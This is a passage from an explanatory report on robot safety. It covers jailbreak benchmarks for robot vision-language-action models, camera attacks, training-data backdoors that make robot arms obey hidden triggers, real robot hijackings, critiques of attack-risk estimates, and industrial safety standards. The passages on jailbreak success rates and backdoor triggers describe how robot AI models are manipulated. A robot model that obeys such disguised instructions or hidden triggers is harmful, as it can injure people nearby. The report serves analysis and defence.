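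Six of the 18 categories concern movement and contact: collisions with people, other robots and objects, excessive force, unsafe motion, and crushing. Four concern the misuse of personal data. The other eight range from theft and trespassing to discrimination and displaying pornography. The incident reports included the study of surgical robots that drew on FDA data, a woman's death at work in Michigan and a Tesla worker's lawsuit. None of these involved an attacker, so the physical categories describe injuries that robots already cause by accident and add malice as another possible cause.

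The researchers wrote five pairs of instructions for each category, each pair with one harmful and one harmless instruction, and generated a picture of a scene where a robot could carry out either. They added 500 pictures from existing robot and driving datasets. The model saw one still picture with each instruction and had to answer "okay" or "deny", so the test involved no robot movement, real or simulated.

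The model rejected 88% of undisguised harmful instructions. Four attack methods did better, averaging about 41% success across the six sets of pictures. Yeke and colleagues then tried two defences: a safety prompt from Google researchers, and RoboGuard, which checks instructions using a set of rules and a map of the scene. Each reduced the average success rate to about 34% or 35%. Neither made the model much less useful, and with RoboGuard it accepted every harmless instruction.

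An average over attack methods makes the defences look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can pick whichever method works. One method, which disguises the harmful idea in different concepts, succeeded at least 93% of the time on four of the six sets, whichever defence was in place. RoboGuard did much better against the machine-written prompts from the 2024 study, cutting their success on the new pictures from 81% to 31%. But on the driving pictures, the same kind of prompts worked more often with Google's safety prompt than without it (82% against 70%). A maker who fitted either defence could fairly claim an improvement, but the defence would do little to stop a determined attacker.

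### Cameras and other sensors

An attacker who cannot give a robot instructions may still be able to change what it detects, for example with a printed pattern, an oddly textured object or a laser. This can make the robot miss obstacles, misread signs or lose track of its position, any of which can lead to a collision. The attacker usually needs a line of sight to the robot and often needs to know a lot about its model.

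*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 500 papers. One of its tables lists 29 attacks on camera vision, of which 20 assumed full access to the model and 15 altered the digital image rather than anything in front of the camera. Someone standing in a warehouse can't alter the digital image, and has full access to the model only if the maker built the robot around one that anyone can download.

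In the hypothetical warehouse, the laser scanner could still trigger the brakes if a pattern fooled the cameras. An attacker who wanted a full-speed collision would therefore have to defeat both the cameras and the scanner.

### Triggers hidden in training data

VLA models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. An attacker who adds tampered recordings to a public dataset can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden link between a trigger, such as a particular object, and behaviour the attacker has chosen. The robot behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary performance tests before sale are unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

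In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor attack in simulation. They tampered with 10% of the demonstrations to make the arm ignore its instruction whenever a box with a toxic-material label was in view, and instead pick up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the work surface. One VLA model, π<sub>0</sub>, did this in 97.0% of trials, and another, OpenVLA, did it in 58.4%. With the box in view, both almost always failed the task they had been given. Neither got worse at its normal work when the box was absent.

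Tampering with one recording in ten is hard to hide from whoever assembles the data. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) lowered the share to 1% in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the average success rate of Zhou and colleagues' method fell to between 8% and 17%, depending on the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues' own method reached 78.2% in simulation across four models, but it requires control over how the model is trained, which takes far more access than uploading recordings.

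Huang and colleagues also tested their method on a real laboratory arm, using two tampered demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, a blue cup, in the scene, the arm placed the cup on a white plate, as the attacker intended, 46 times and failed its assigned task 72 times. The second figure overstates the attack's effect, because an arm trained only on clean demonstrations failed in 30 of 80 trials with no trigger present. Making a robot fail is also much easier than making it do what an attacker chooses, and the near-100% success rates in *BadVLA* (2025) were for making simulated robots fail.

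Looking for suspicious objects would not catch every trigger. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a trigger hidden in the wording of the instruction produced the attacker's chosen result 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.2% for a visual trigger. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger was the arm's starting position, and reported success rates were roughly 90% to 97% across five tasks.

Evidence on removing backdoors is mixed. Huang and colleagues retrained a compromised model on clean data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%. Preliminary results in *TMT* (2026) are more encouraging. With the trigger present, a model with Zhou and colleagues' backdoor completed 0.4% of its simulated tasks before cleaning and 94.8% after. The two studies used different backdoors and cleaning methods, so both results may be right. A buyer would still want to know which backdoors a cleaning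 method had failed to remove.

### The robot's own software and network

Attackers can take over the computer a robot's model runs on instead of fooling the model. To do this, they need a software flaw and a connection, which may require being within wireless range. They can then use the robot's cameras, microphones and motors much as its maker could.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot on sale for about $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the work and could take complete control of a G1 from within Bluetooth range, without touching it. An intruder could spy through the robot, tamper with its movements or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). A compromised G1 could also attack another one nearby. Laflamme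 tried this on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far an attack would spread through a building full of them.

By early August Unitree had fixed the flaw in its cloud service that let people take over robots they didn't own. Later that month The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported there was still no confirmed firmware update for the remaining flaws.

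Laflamme was happy with Unitree's cooperation, but Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found an earlier wireless flaw in four of its models, were not. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, they contacted the company in May 2025, it stopped replying in July, and they went public in September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. The attack the pair published gave complete access to the robot but only restarted it. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models.

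An attacker with access to a robot's computer could also plant a trigger after training, which an examiner would not find even by checking every training recording. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes doing this by changing a few stored bits of a VLA model. In simulation, the model's task success fell from 95% to 7.5% when a red mug was in view and barely changed when it wasn't.

### The service that a fleet shares

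The attacks described so far mostly affect one robot or others close to it. Feng and colleagues treat the cloud as a separate layer of the system, which includes software updates, training and the data that flows between a fleet and its shared models. An attacker can get into that layer from another country and may need only one password.

Makris found that every Yarbo robot lawnmower had the same built-in password. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that access to one mower effectively gave access to the worldwide fleet. Myle, in *Why 11,000 Yarbo Robot Lawn Mowers Are A Security Nightmare*, adds that the company's updates reset passwords to the default, so an owner who had changed the password could become vulnerable again.

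To prove the point, Makris, who was in Germany, remotely drove a mower in the United States at Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge who was lying in its path. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* quotes Hollister's account of the machine climbing onto his chest. The mower has blades and weighs 200 pounds, about the same as the hypothetical warehouse robot, but Hollister was unharmed because Makris did not want to hurt him.

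In February 2026 a developer found that he could control about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums around the world and use their cameras and microphones, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). DJI fixed the flaw with automatic updates, and The Dallas Express noted no reports of widespread misuse. The shared service exposed every vacuum at once, but it also let DJI fix them without waiting for thousands of owners to act. Banning remote updates would therefore remove one route for attackers but leave other flaws open for much longer.

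### Attacks on robots in people's homes

The clearest case of hostile strangers taking over deployed robots involves Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in the United States in May 2024. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like snatches of a voice coming from his vacuum. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) says he opened the app and saw that someone outside his household was using its live camera and remote control. The same day, a vacuum in Los Angeles chased a dog around a home while strangers shouted abuse through its speaker, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Five days later, racial slurs came from the speaker of another vacuum in El Paso until its owners unplugged it.

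Nobody seems to know how many machines the attackers reached. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) records that Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. If the company was right, the attackers needed no special knowledge of robots.

The reports describe spying, abuse and nuisance, but mention no injuries. The general machinery standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, so most or all of these incidents would not count, though Swenson's family might consider what happened to them harmful.

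It is reasonable to conclude from the lack of documented injuries that attackers have rarely hurt people with robots so far. Three vacuum cleaners that were hacked to swear made international news, so regular injuries would probably have been reported too.

But the lack of injuries may owe as much to the kinds of robots attacked as to the attackers' restraint. Whoever chased the dog in Los Angeles evidently wanted to frighten, but was steering a small vacuum cleaner. The same person in control of a Yarbo mower could have killed the dog. Robots that are heavy, connected and close to people are still fairly uncommon, and a short record without injuries proves as little about their safety as Tesla's 380,000 miles did about the safety of its taxis.

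Investigators could also miss an attack. Layne had to find robot deaths by searching for keywords, and a report that a robot "moved unexpectedly" would look much the same whether the cause was a bug or an intruder. Investigators would have to examine the robot's logs to tell the difference, and an intruder with full control may be able to erase them. There is no reason to think that past deaths were attacks, but nobody could rule it out from the injury records.

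### Why an attack success rate is not a rate of harm

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and in an experiment the researchers make all the attempts. An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by a measure such as hours worked. To estimate an injury rate from an attack success rate, an analyst would need to know how often anyone attempts the attack, whether attackers have the access that the researchers had, whether the brakes or another safeguard intervene, and whether a person is within reach.

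The harm an attack causes depends on how often it is tried as well as how often it works, so an attack with a 97% success rate injures nobody if it is never tried. An attack that works 1% of the time could still be serious if the attacker can try it through the server on all 500 warehouse robots, since it would be expected to work on about five of them. Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed at least once. If each try has a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 88% (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>).

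Studies also count very different events as successful attacks. For the robot dog, one successful "bomb delivery" was walking forward a metre and sitting down. For the driving model, success was a piece of text, and in RoboJailBench it is the word "okay". RoboJailBench also gives each of its 18 categories the same number of specially made scenes, so agreeing to crush a hand counts the same as agreeing to keep someone's data without consent. *TrustVLA* (2026) measures how much of a robot's normal task performance an attack eliminates. An attack that only made an arm freeze whenever the trigger appeared would score 100%, even though freezing is often the safest thing an arm can do.

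A failed attack can be more dangerous than a successful one. Huang and colleagues broke the attacker's task into stages and found that, with one older method, the arm often picked up the trigger object and let go of it without leaving it stably on the plate. The gap between those two stages was 45 percentage points, and all of those trials counted as failed attacks. Dropping a cup on a table does little harm. If the arm instead let go of a 10 kg box at head height, the attack would still count as a failure, but the box could land on someone kneeling below.

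## How much of the risk comes from attackers?

Nobody has measured what share of the harm from robots with learned controllers comes from attacks. The most specific estimate is 1.6%, from Failure-First, a small research project led by Adrian Wedd. Its inputs are mostly guesses, and plausible changes to them can move the share from negligible to nearly all of the harm. In a typical warehouse, ordinary use probably causes more harm than attacks on individual robots, but this is much less certain when a single attack can reach a whole fleet.

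### The 60-to-1 estimate

Failure-First's *The biggest threat to robot safety* (2026) argues that ordinary people giving ordinary instructions are a bigger danger than hackers. The wording is harmless, but something in the surroundings makes the instruction dangerous. In Failure-First's *The Unintentional Adversary*, for example, a manager who is behind schedule tells a driverless forklift to skip its stability check, but the pallet is unevenly loaded.

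In a March 2026 report, the Failure-First project compared how many dangerous instructions a single robot would fail to catch per hour of ordinary use with how many attacks on it would succeed per hour. For ordinary use, the project assumed 60 instructions an hour, 1% of them dangerous in their surroundings, and a robot that catches 90% of the dangerous ones. That gives 60 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.06 uncaught dangerous instructions an hour, or about one every 17 hours. For attacks, the project assumed one attempt every 100 hours and a 10% success rate, which gives 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 successful attacks an hour. Under these assumptions, the rate for ordinary use is 60 times the rate for attacks.

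If ordinary use causes 60 units of harm for every unit from attacks, a perfect defence against attacks can remove only one of the 61 units, or 1.6% of the total. Failure-First gives the example of a team that cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 0.1%. This hundredfold reduction lowers total harm only from 61 units to 60.01.

The ratio of 60:1 applies to a robot that has just started work. The project also assumes that models follow their safety instructions less reliably the longer they run, with reliability falling exponentially with a time constant of five hours. It acknowledges that the decline may follow some other curve. Under the exponential assumption, by the end of an eight-hour shift the robot would catch only about 18% of dangerous instructions, and the ratio would be about 490:1. The calculations below use the starting ratio, which gives more weight to attacks.

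### Where the inputs come from

The attack rate has the weakest support. In a follow-up report, Failure-First found no published figures for attacks on deployed robots of this kind and called its own number "essentially ungrounded". For comparison, it cites incident reports from American critical infrastructure, which suggest roughly one targeted incident per million operating hours. Shops face up to 0.2 shoplifting attempts per opening hour, a rate up to 200,000 times higher. For a robot inside a warehouse, Failure-First suggests one attempt every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, far fewer than its original estimate assumed.

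The 10% success rate is Failure-First's baseline for standard jailbreaks against a mix of more and less vulnerable models, and the project puts the rate lower for the strongest models. But Failure-First also reports 72.4% from its own tests of attacks designed for VLA models, and its technical report *Unintentional Adversary* gives 42.9% from a larger set of trials. All of these tests measured written answers, not robot movements. The assumed 90% catch rate may be too high, since the most cautious system in the SafeAgentBench tests refused only 10% of openly hazardous instructions.

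The share of instructions that are dangerous is the hardest input to estimate, and the follow-up estimated it in three ways. One estimate began with the 77 severe robot accidents in the OSHA reports. The project estimated that American industrial robots ran for 8.7 billion hours over the period, which makes about nine severe accidents per billion hours. It then assumed that safeguards stop 99.9% of dangerous situations and that a robot performs 60 operations an hour, which gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or one dangerous operation in seven million.

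With that figure in the formula, ordinary use produces 60 × 0.00000015 × 0.10 = 0.0000009 uncaught dangerous instructions an hour. Successful attacks, at 0.001 an hour, are then about 1,100 times as common. The project sets this result aside because most of these robots work in cages, with mature safeguards and surroundings that rarely change. That's a reasonable objection, because situations like a person kneeling to reach a bottom shelf don't arise inside a robot cage. The accident count is also too low, because the OSHA reports cover only part of the country while the robot count covers all of it. But the 0.00000015 figure would have to be about 67,000 times higher to reach the assumed 1%.

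A second approach used data from driverless trucks at mines in New South Wales, which had 3.2 incidents per million tons hauled. The project converted this to about one incident per 9,000 instructions, then guessed how often safeguards prevent incidents. If they stop 90% of dangerous situations, about 0.1% of instructions are dangerous, and if they stop 99%, about 1% are.

The project also cites a handbook of human error from the nuclear industry, which puts the chance of a mistake in a routine task at about 1%. The project treats the match with its own 1% figure as support. This is weak evidence, because the rate at which plant operators press the wrong button is almost no guide to how often a sensible instruction becomes dangerous because of something in the robot's surroundings, such as a leaning stack of cartons.

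The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the project's original values for the rest.

| Changed input | Uncaught dangerous instructions per hour | Successful attacks per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.001 | 60:1 |
| 72.4% of attacks succeed | 0.06 | 0.00724 | 8:1 |
| The robot catches only 10% of dangerous instructions | 0.54 | 0.001 | 540:1 |
| One attack attempt every 100,000 hours | 0.06 | 0.000001 | 60,000:1 |
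| One instruction in seven million is dangerous | 0.0000009 | 0.001 | 0.0009:1 |

The project ran a similar check and called the ratio robust. It found that the ratio would reach 1:1 only if attacks became 60 times as frequent or the robot caught 99.83% of dangerous instructions. But several inputs can be wrong at once, and because nobody has measured them, a factor of four would be a small error in each. Changing three inputs by that factor, to 15 instructions an hour, 0.25% of them dangerous, and one attack attempt every 25 hours, lowers the ratio to just under 1:1.

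The March report also makes mistakes in its arithmetic. It says that ordinary use dominates from the first hour "under any plausible parameter values", but in its own "extremely conservative" case, with one instruction an hour and 0.1% of instructions dangerous, attacks start out ten times as common. The report says ordinary use overtakes attacks within hours as the robot becomes less careful. That never happens, because even a robot that caught nothing would let through 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 dangerous instructions an hour, which only equals the attack rate.

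The follow-up's summary gives a range of 1.5:1 to 18,000:1, but its worked cases run from 0.005:1, for a military-style system under constant attack, to 300,000:1, for a busy warehouse that is hardly ever attacked. The case labelled 18,000 works out to 180,000. The summary puts the central estimate between 30 and 100, but the workings give 600. These discrepancies don't prove that attacks cause a large share of the harm, and the project's more realistic attack rates for warehouses would make that share smaller. But the 1.6% figure is too unreliable to support a rule about what certifiers may ignore.

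### Events are not injuries

The ratio compares dangerous instructions that the robot failed to catch with attacks that got the robot to comply, so it doesn't measure injuries. For the invented fleet of 500 robots, which works two million hours a year, the original inputs imply 120,000 uncaught dangerous instructions and 2,000 successful attacks annually. If even one in a hundred of those instructions broke a bone, the fleet would injure 1,200 people a year and its owner would surely have to shut it down. So most of these events must end harmlessly, for example when somebody notices the badly placed box and moves it.

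The project's technical report defines expected harm as the probability of an event times the probability that it injures someone times the severity of the injury. The 60:1 ratio omits severity and treats both kinds of event as equally likely to cause an injury. Failure-First acknowledges that attacks may be more severe. If a successful attack were ten times as likely to hurt someone as an uncaught instruction, and the injuries were six times as serious on average, the two sources would cause equal harm.

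One reason to expect a correction in that direction is that an attacker who wants to hurt someone can wait until a person is within reach. But many attackers have other aims. The strangers who took over robot vacuums in 2024 used them to shout abuse, and a thief who breaks into a warehouse robot may want to go unnoticed.

*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) uses a small power grid to show that accounting for severity can change which safety measure looks best. In a given period, the grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout that leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, and a 1% chance of a severe one that leaves 1,000 unmet. Eliminating the moderate blackout cuts the chance of any failure from 11% to 1%, but expected losses fall only from 11.5 to 10 megawatt-hours. Eliminating the severe one cuts the chance of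 failure only from 11% to 10%, but expected losses fall to 1.5 megawatt-hours. An engineer trying to minimize the number of blackouts would therefore choose a different repair from one trying to minimize unmet demand. The Failure-First ratio is also a count of events, so it doesn't reflect their severity.

### One attack on 500 robots

The estimate also assumes that each successful attack affects one robot. If every successful attack instead went through the warehouse fleet's server and changed all 500 robots, the attack rate would rise from 0.001 to 0.5 affected robots per robot-hour. The ratio of dangerous events from ordinary use to those from attacks would fall from 60:1 to 0.12:1 (0.06 divided by 0.5), so attacks would cause about eight times as many as ordinary use.

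That calculation is an extreme case because it implies 2,000 successful takeovers of the whole fleet every year. A mixture of fleet-wide and single-robot attacks is more realistic. If about one in eight successful attacks reached all 500 robots and the rest reached only one each, the two sides would be roughly equal. A single fleet-wide takeover a year, on top of the 2,000 attacks on individual robots, would lower the ratio only to 48:1.

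The comparison looks very different in injuries. In the first calculation for this fleet, braking failures caused 0.2 injuries a year. If an intruder disabled the brakes on every robot at once and one robot in 50 then hurt somebody, the attack would cause ten injuries, as many as ordinary braking failures cause in 50 years. On these figures, one attack every 50 years would do as much harm as the failures that engineers normally analyse, and one every ten years would do five times as much.

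Simultaneous failures can also happen without an attacker. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that robots sharing model weights can all fail in the same way at once. A bad update could cause the entire fleet to misjudge black overtrousers. Such accidental failures belong on the non-attack side of the ratio, which has no term for them either. They would usually be less concentrated than an attack, because each robot would first have to encounter someone wearing black overtrousers. A staged rollout, in which ten robots get the update a week before the others, would limit the damage from a bad update. It would also slow an intruder who had to use the normal update process.

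### Can an attack have a probability?

To compare attacks with accidents on one scale, an analyst has to estimate how often attacks will happen. Engineers disagree about whether such estimates can be meaningful.

Braband works on railway safety at Siemens, where engineers routinely calculate failure rates from experience. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), he argues that this probabilistic approach does not really apply to targeted attacks, because they do not occur at random and experience can become worthless the moment someone discovers a new vulnerability. He also sharply criticises a draft industrial security standard, which failed its vote, for scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. The scores were only ranks, so nothing established that a "possible" attack (3) was three times as likely as a "remote" one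 (1). Braband prefers to set defences by the attacker's capability, on a scale from casual or accidental interference to skilled and highly motivated attackers with extensive resources.

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin reaches a similar conclusion by tracing how the meaning of "how often" changes as people learn more about a vulnerability. For example, while nobody knows about the software bug that makes the warehouse robot lose its newest scan, or somebody knows it exists but cannot trigger it, the bug strikes whenever the bad timing happens to occur. Engineers could in principle count those occasions. After someone works out how to trigger the bug, the rate depends on who has the method and what they want. Once they have installed the method on the robots, they can choose the rate. Ladkin thinks "probability" is the wrong engineering term for the last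 two stages, since the deciding factor may be that the intruder has just quarrelled with a lover. He would instead record how close a vulnerability is to being used and how severe a hazard it could trigger.

Attack rates can also change while a certificate is still valid. IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported, warns that an attack requiring a government's resources today may later be possible for amateurs using other people's tools. Past data are poor predictors of attacks, though they help engineers check the failure rates of mechanical parts. AI is already lowering the skill that some attacks require. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an apparently low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. Those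 devices were not robots, but a robot fleet's server is also connected to the internet.

*Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) makes a reasonable case for using probabilities anyway. It argues that success rates describe some methods of attack very well, such as tricking staff into giving away access. The fleet owner could send fake emails to 200 employees and count how many reveal a password. This would measure how well the attack works, but the number of real attempts would still be unknown.

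A different answer is to treat probability as a measure of the assessor's own uncertainty, given what the assessor knows, rather than as a frequency. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework that uses probability this way, as people do when they give odds on an election that will happen only once. After the attacks of September 2001, Paté-Cornell and Guikema used probabilistic risk analysis in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* to prioritize threats and countermeasures, because there were too many possible attacks to defend against them all equally.

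Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, object that attackers often know things that the defenders' experts do not. An assessor may reasonably estimate a 1% chance of a server break-in this year, but an intruder who already has the password knows more than the assessor and decides whether to attack.

Attackers also adapt, which causes a problem for the common practice of calculating risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council examined this practice in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Multiplying the three as separate quantities assumes that they are independent, but intelligent attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequence are both high. Cox warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the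 formula could fail to direct money to the best reductions in risk.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of taking over a warehouse robot with spoken instructions and a 20% chance through the server. A new filter cuts the first chance to 1%. An attacker who switches to the server still has a 20% chance, so the chance of success falls by a third, not by the 97% an analyst would report by assuming that the attacker kept using speech. A successful attack would also now reach 500 robots instead of one. An analyst could also underestimate the benefit of a defence, because a visible one may deter some attackers. The National Research Council recommended exploring models in which attackers respond to defences, but conceded that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

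Much of this disagreement is about different parts of the same calculation. *“Security Risk” and Probability* (Thomas, 2017) lists what a successful attack depends on: a vulnerability, a motivated attacker, that attacker's capability, the defences, and whether somebody has already broken in. A robot maker can test for vulnerabilities and try out its defences. It can't measure attackers' motives in a comparable way, and Thomas notes that their capability may change overnight if somebody leaks a government's hacking tools.

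The critics seem right that a single figure for attack frequency, like Failure-First's one attempt every 100 hours, deserves little trust. But anyone who decides how much to spend on server security is already assuming some frequency, even if they never state it. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) suggests using probability more modestly, to test how sensitive a conclusion is or to set how much confidence a system needs. The 50-year figure for the warehouse fleet works this way. A regulator can't know how often someone will take over the fleet, but may still be able to judge whether once in 50 years is too often to dismiss.

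### Why the larger share need not get the next dollar

Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues separate the question of which risks are most threatening from the question of which countermeasures are most cost-effective, and the answers can differ. Failure-First's conclusion that safety spending should be proportional to expected harm therefore would not follow even if the 60:1 ratio were correct.

Suppose a fleet would cause 61 injuries over its lifetime, 60 through ordinary use and one through an attack. Giving every robot its own password costs $20,000 and halves the expected harm from attacks, which prevents half an injury. Better cameras cost $2 million and prevent 10% of the injuries from ordinary use, or six. The passwords prevent 2.5 injuries per $100,000, and the cameras prevent 0.3. The passwords should come first, even though they address the smaller risk. Splitting a $200,000 budget in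 proportion to injuries would leave about $3,300 for preventing attacks, too little to pay for the passwords.

These costs are invented, but cheap defences are sometimes missing in practice, as with the Yarbo lawnmowers that all had the same password. Once the owner has paid for the passwords, the next dollar may well be best spent on the cameras. The 1.6% figure would be useful at that point if it were reliable, because it limits how much harm further defences against attacks could prevent. A $2 million project to prevent the remaining half an injury from attacks would be poor value.

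A small share may also result from defences that already exist. If attacks cause little harm at a company with a well-protected server, that is no reason to stop protecting it. Some measures reduce harm from both attacks and accidents, so a company doesn't have to decide whether to fund them as safety or security. Failure-First recommends force limits, monitoring of the space around the robot, and restrictions on where and how it works. A limit on the arm's force protects the picker whether a confused supervisor or an intruder gave the order, as long as the intruder can't change the limit.

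The project still wants regulators to consider attacks, and in a 2026 statement Wedd asks them to require adversarial testing before these robots work near people, as long as it includes ordinary-looking instructions in dangerous surroundings. Failure-First adds that every certificate should state what the examiners did not test. Certifiers also have to ask whether the harm from attacks is tolerable in itself, and they can't judge that from a percentage alone, because 1.6% of 61 injuries is about one injury, while 1.6% of 6,100 is about 100.

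### Which measurements would help

A fleet owner could estimate the share of dangerous instructions fairly cheaply by having reviewers check a random sample against camera footage. At 60 instructions an hour each, 500 working robots receive 30,000 an hour. Suppose the reviewers check 20,000 of these. If 1% were dangerous, they would find about 200. If they found none, the owner could be 95% confident that the true share was below 0.015%, low enough to bring the original ratio under 1:1. At a minute per instruction, the review would take about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work. The reviewers would need a clear definition of "dangerous", and the cameras would miss some hazards, such as a crushed carton on the far side of a pallet. Failure-First also proposes asking staff in mines, warehouses and hospitals how often particular situations arise, without telling them that the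 examples came from research on attacks.

Deliberate tests are needed to estimate how many dangerous instructions the robot catches, because waiting for rare failures takes too long. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that first finds roughly where a system begins to fail and then concentrates the tests there. In the warehouse, this might mean running tests with hundreds of stacks that are close to toppling. Testers would then have to weight the results by how often such stacks occur, or the failure rate would look far too high. Records of near misses and injuries would connect these failures to actual harm.

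Failure-First suggests tagging each reported incident as hostile, not hostile or unknown. Fleet owners could pool these records with their hours of operation to estimate an attack rate, which would at least replace the comparison with shoplifting. However, the rate would be based on past attackers and could be out of date within weeks.

The number of robots that one intrusion can reach is easier to measure than the attack rate. A security tester can start with one stolen password or compromised robot and count how many other robots will then accept the tester's commands. If the count is 500, the owner can divide the fleet into ten groups with separate credentials and separate approval for updates, then repeat the test. If the count falls to 50, the worst single intrusion would do about 90% less harm, however often attacks occur.

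## Which hazards do today's robot standards and laws cover?

Current robot standards are strongest on moving parts that can hit or crush people, and on faults in the circuits that should stop those parts. From 20 January 2027, EU law will also require makers to protect machines against reasonably foreseeable attacks. Standards and laws are much vaguer about a robot that works as designed but leaves a heavy box where it will fall on someone. EU law will probably not require an outside examiner to assess the learned model that chose where to put the box.

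A standard is a technical document that specialists have agreed on, and following it is usually voluntary. In the EU, the European Commission officially lists some standards as "harmonised". If a machine follows one of these, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### How a robot standard works

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards give a general method for all machines, type B standards cover one subject, such as emergency stops, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, usually called ISO 10218-1, is the type C standard for industrial robots. It takes precedence where it differs from a type A or type B standard. Its third edition came out in February 2025.

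An annex lists the significant hazards of industrial robots, which gives designers a starting point. Suppose the hazard is that a hand could get caught between the hypothetical warehouse robot's gripper and a shelf. The designers estimate how bad the injury could be, how often staff reach into that space, and whether a person could pull away in time. They then try to remove the hazard, perhaps by reshaping the gripper so that it has no gap that could trap a finger. If some danger remains, they add protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm when it meets resistance. They use a label and the manual to warn people about any remaining risk. Finally, the maker must check that each measure works.

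ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine because much of the danger depends on its tool and its task. An arm holding a welding torch needs different precautions from the same arm holding a foam block. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, from design and commissioning through maintenance to disposal. The integrator, the company that combines the robot with its tools and surroundings, assesses the installation's safety. This works well for a welding cell, where the integrator knows the task in advance. It works less well for a warehouse robot whose supervisors invent new tasks for it months after the integrator has left.

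### How reliable a safety function has to be

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). Designers determine the required level from the same estimates of severity, exposure and the chance of escape. A type C standard can also set the level directly, as DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains.

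Each level corresponds to an average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if the safety function doesn't work when someone needs it, so a fault that makes the robot brake unnecessarily does not count. Level d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million (10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour). Level e is ten times stricter, at 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

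ISO 10218-1 requires level d for most industrial robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes two ways to meet this requirement. The maker can duplicate the circuit so that no single fault disables it, or show that the rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.

If the warehouse robots' braking circuit only just met that limit, it would fail dangerously about 0.89 times over the fleet's two million hours a year. If each failure went unnoticed until the robot next met someone, and half of those people didn't get out of the way, the fleet would injure about 0.44 people a year. A fleet could therefore meet the standard and still injure more than twice as many people as the one in the original example, which injured 0.2 a year.

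Makers can lower the failure rate with better parts, duplicate channels or automatic self-tests. One permitted design has a single channel and a separate tester, which must detect at least 60% of dangerous faults. The tester must either run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or run each time the function is needed and still prevent the hazard. The warehouse robot brakes for someone about twice an hour, so under the 100-times rule its tester would have to run at least once every 18 seconds.

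Software does not wear out at a steady rate, so ISO 13849-1 addresses bugs by prescribing how programmers specify, review and test their code. The standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, and DGUV notes that it does not cover IT security. It does require designers to reduce people's motivation to defeat safeguards, such as a worker's motivation to tape over a scanner that keeps halting the robot.

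A high performance level does nothing to correct a functional insufficiency. If a scanner cannot detect matt black overtrousers, making its electronics ten times as reliable means only that it will fail to detect them for longer before it breaks. (Standards for learned components, a later subject, try to deal with this problem.)

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Limits on contact force are based on the pressure at which contact begins to hurt, which is well below the level that causes bruises or fractures. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this pain threshold on different parts of the body using a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres.

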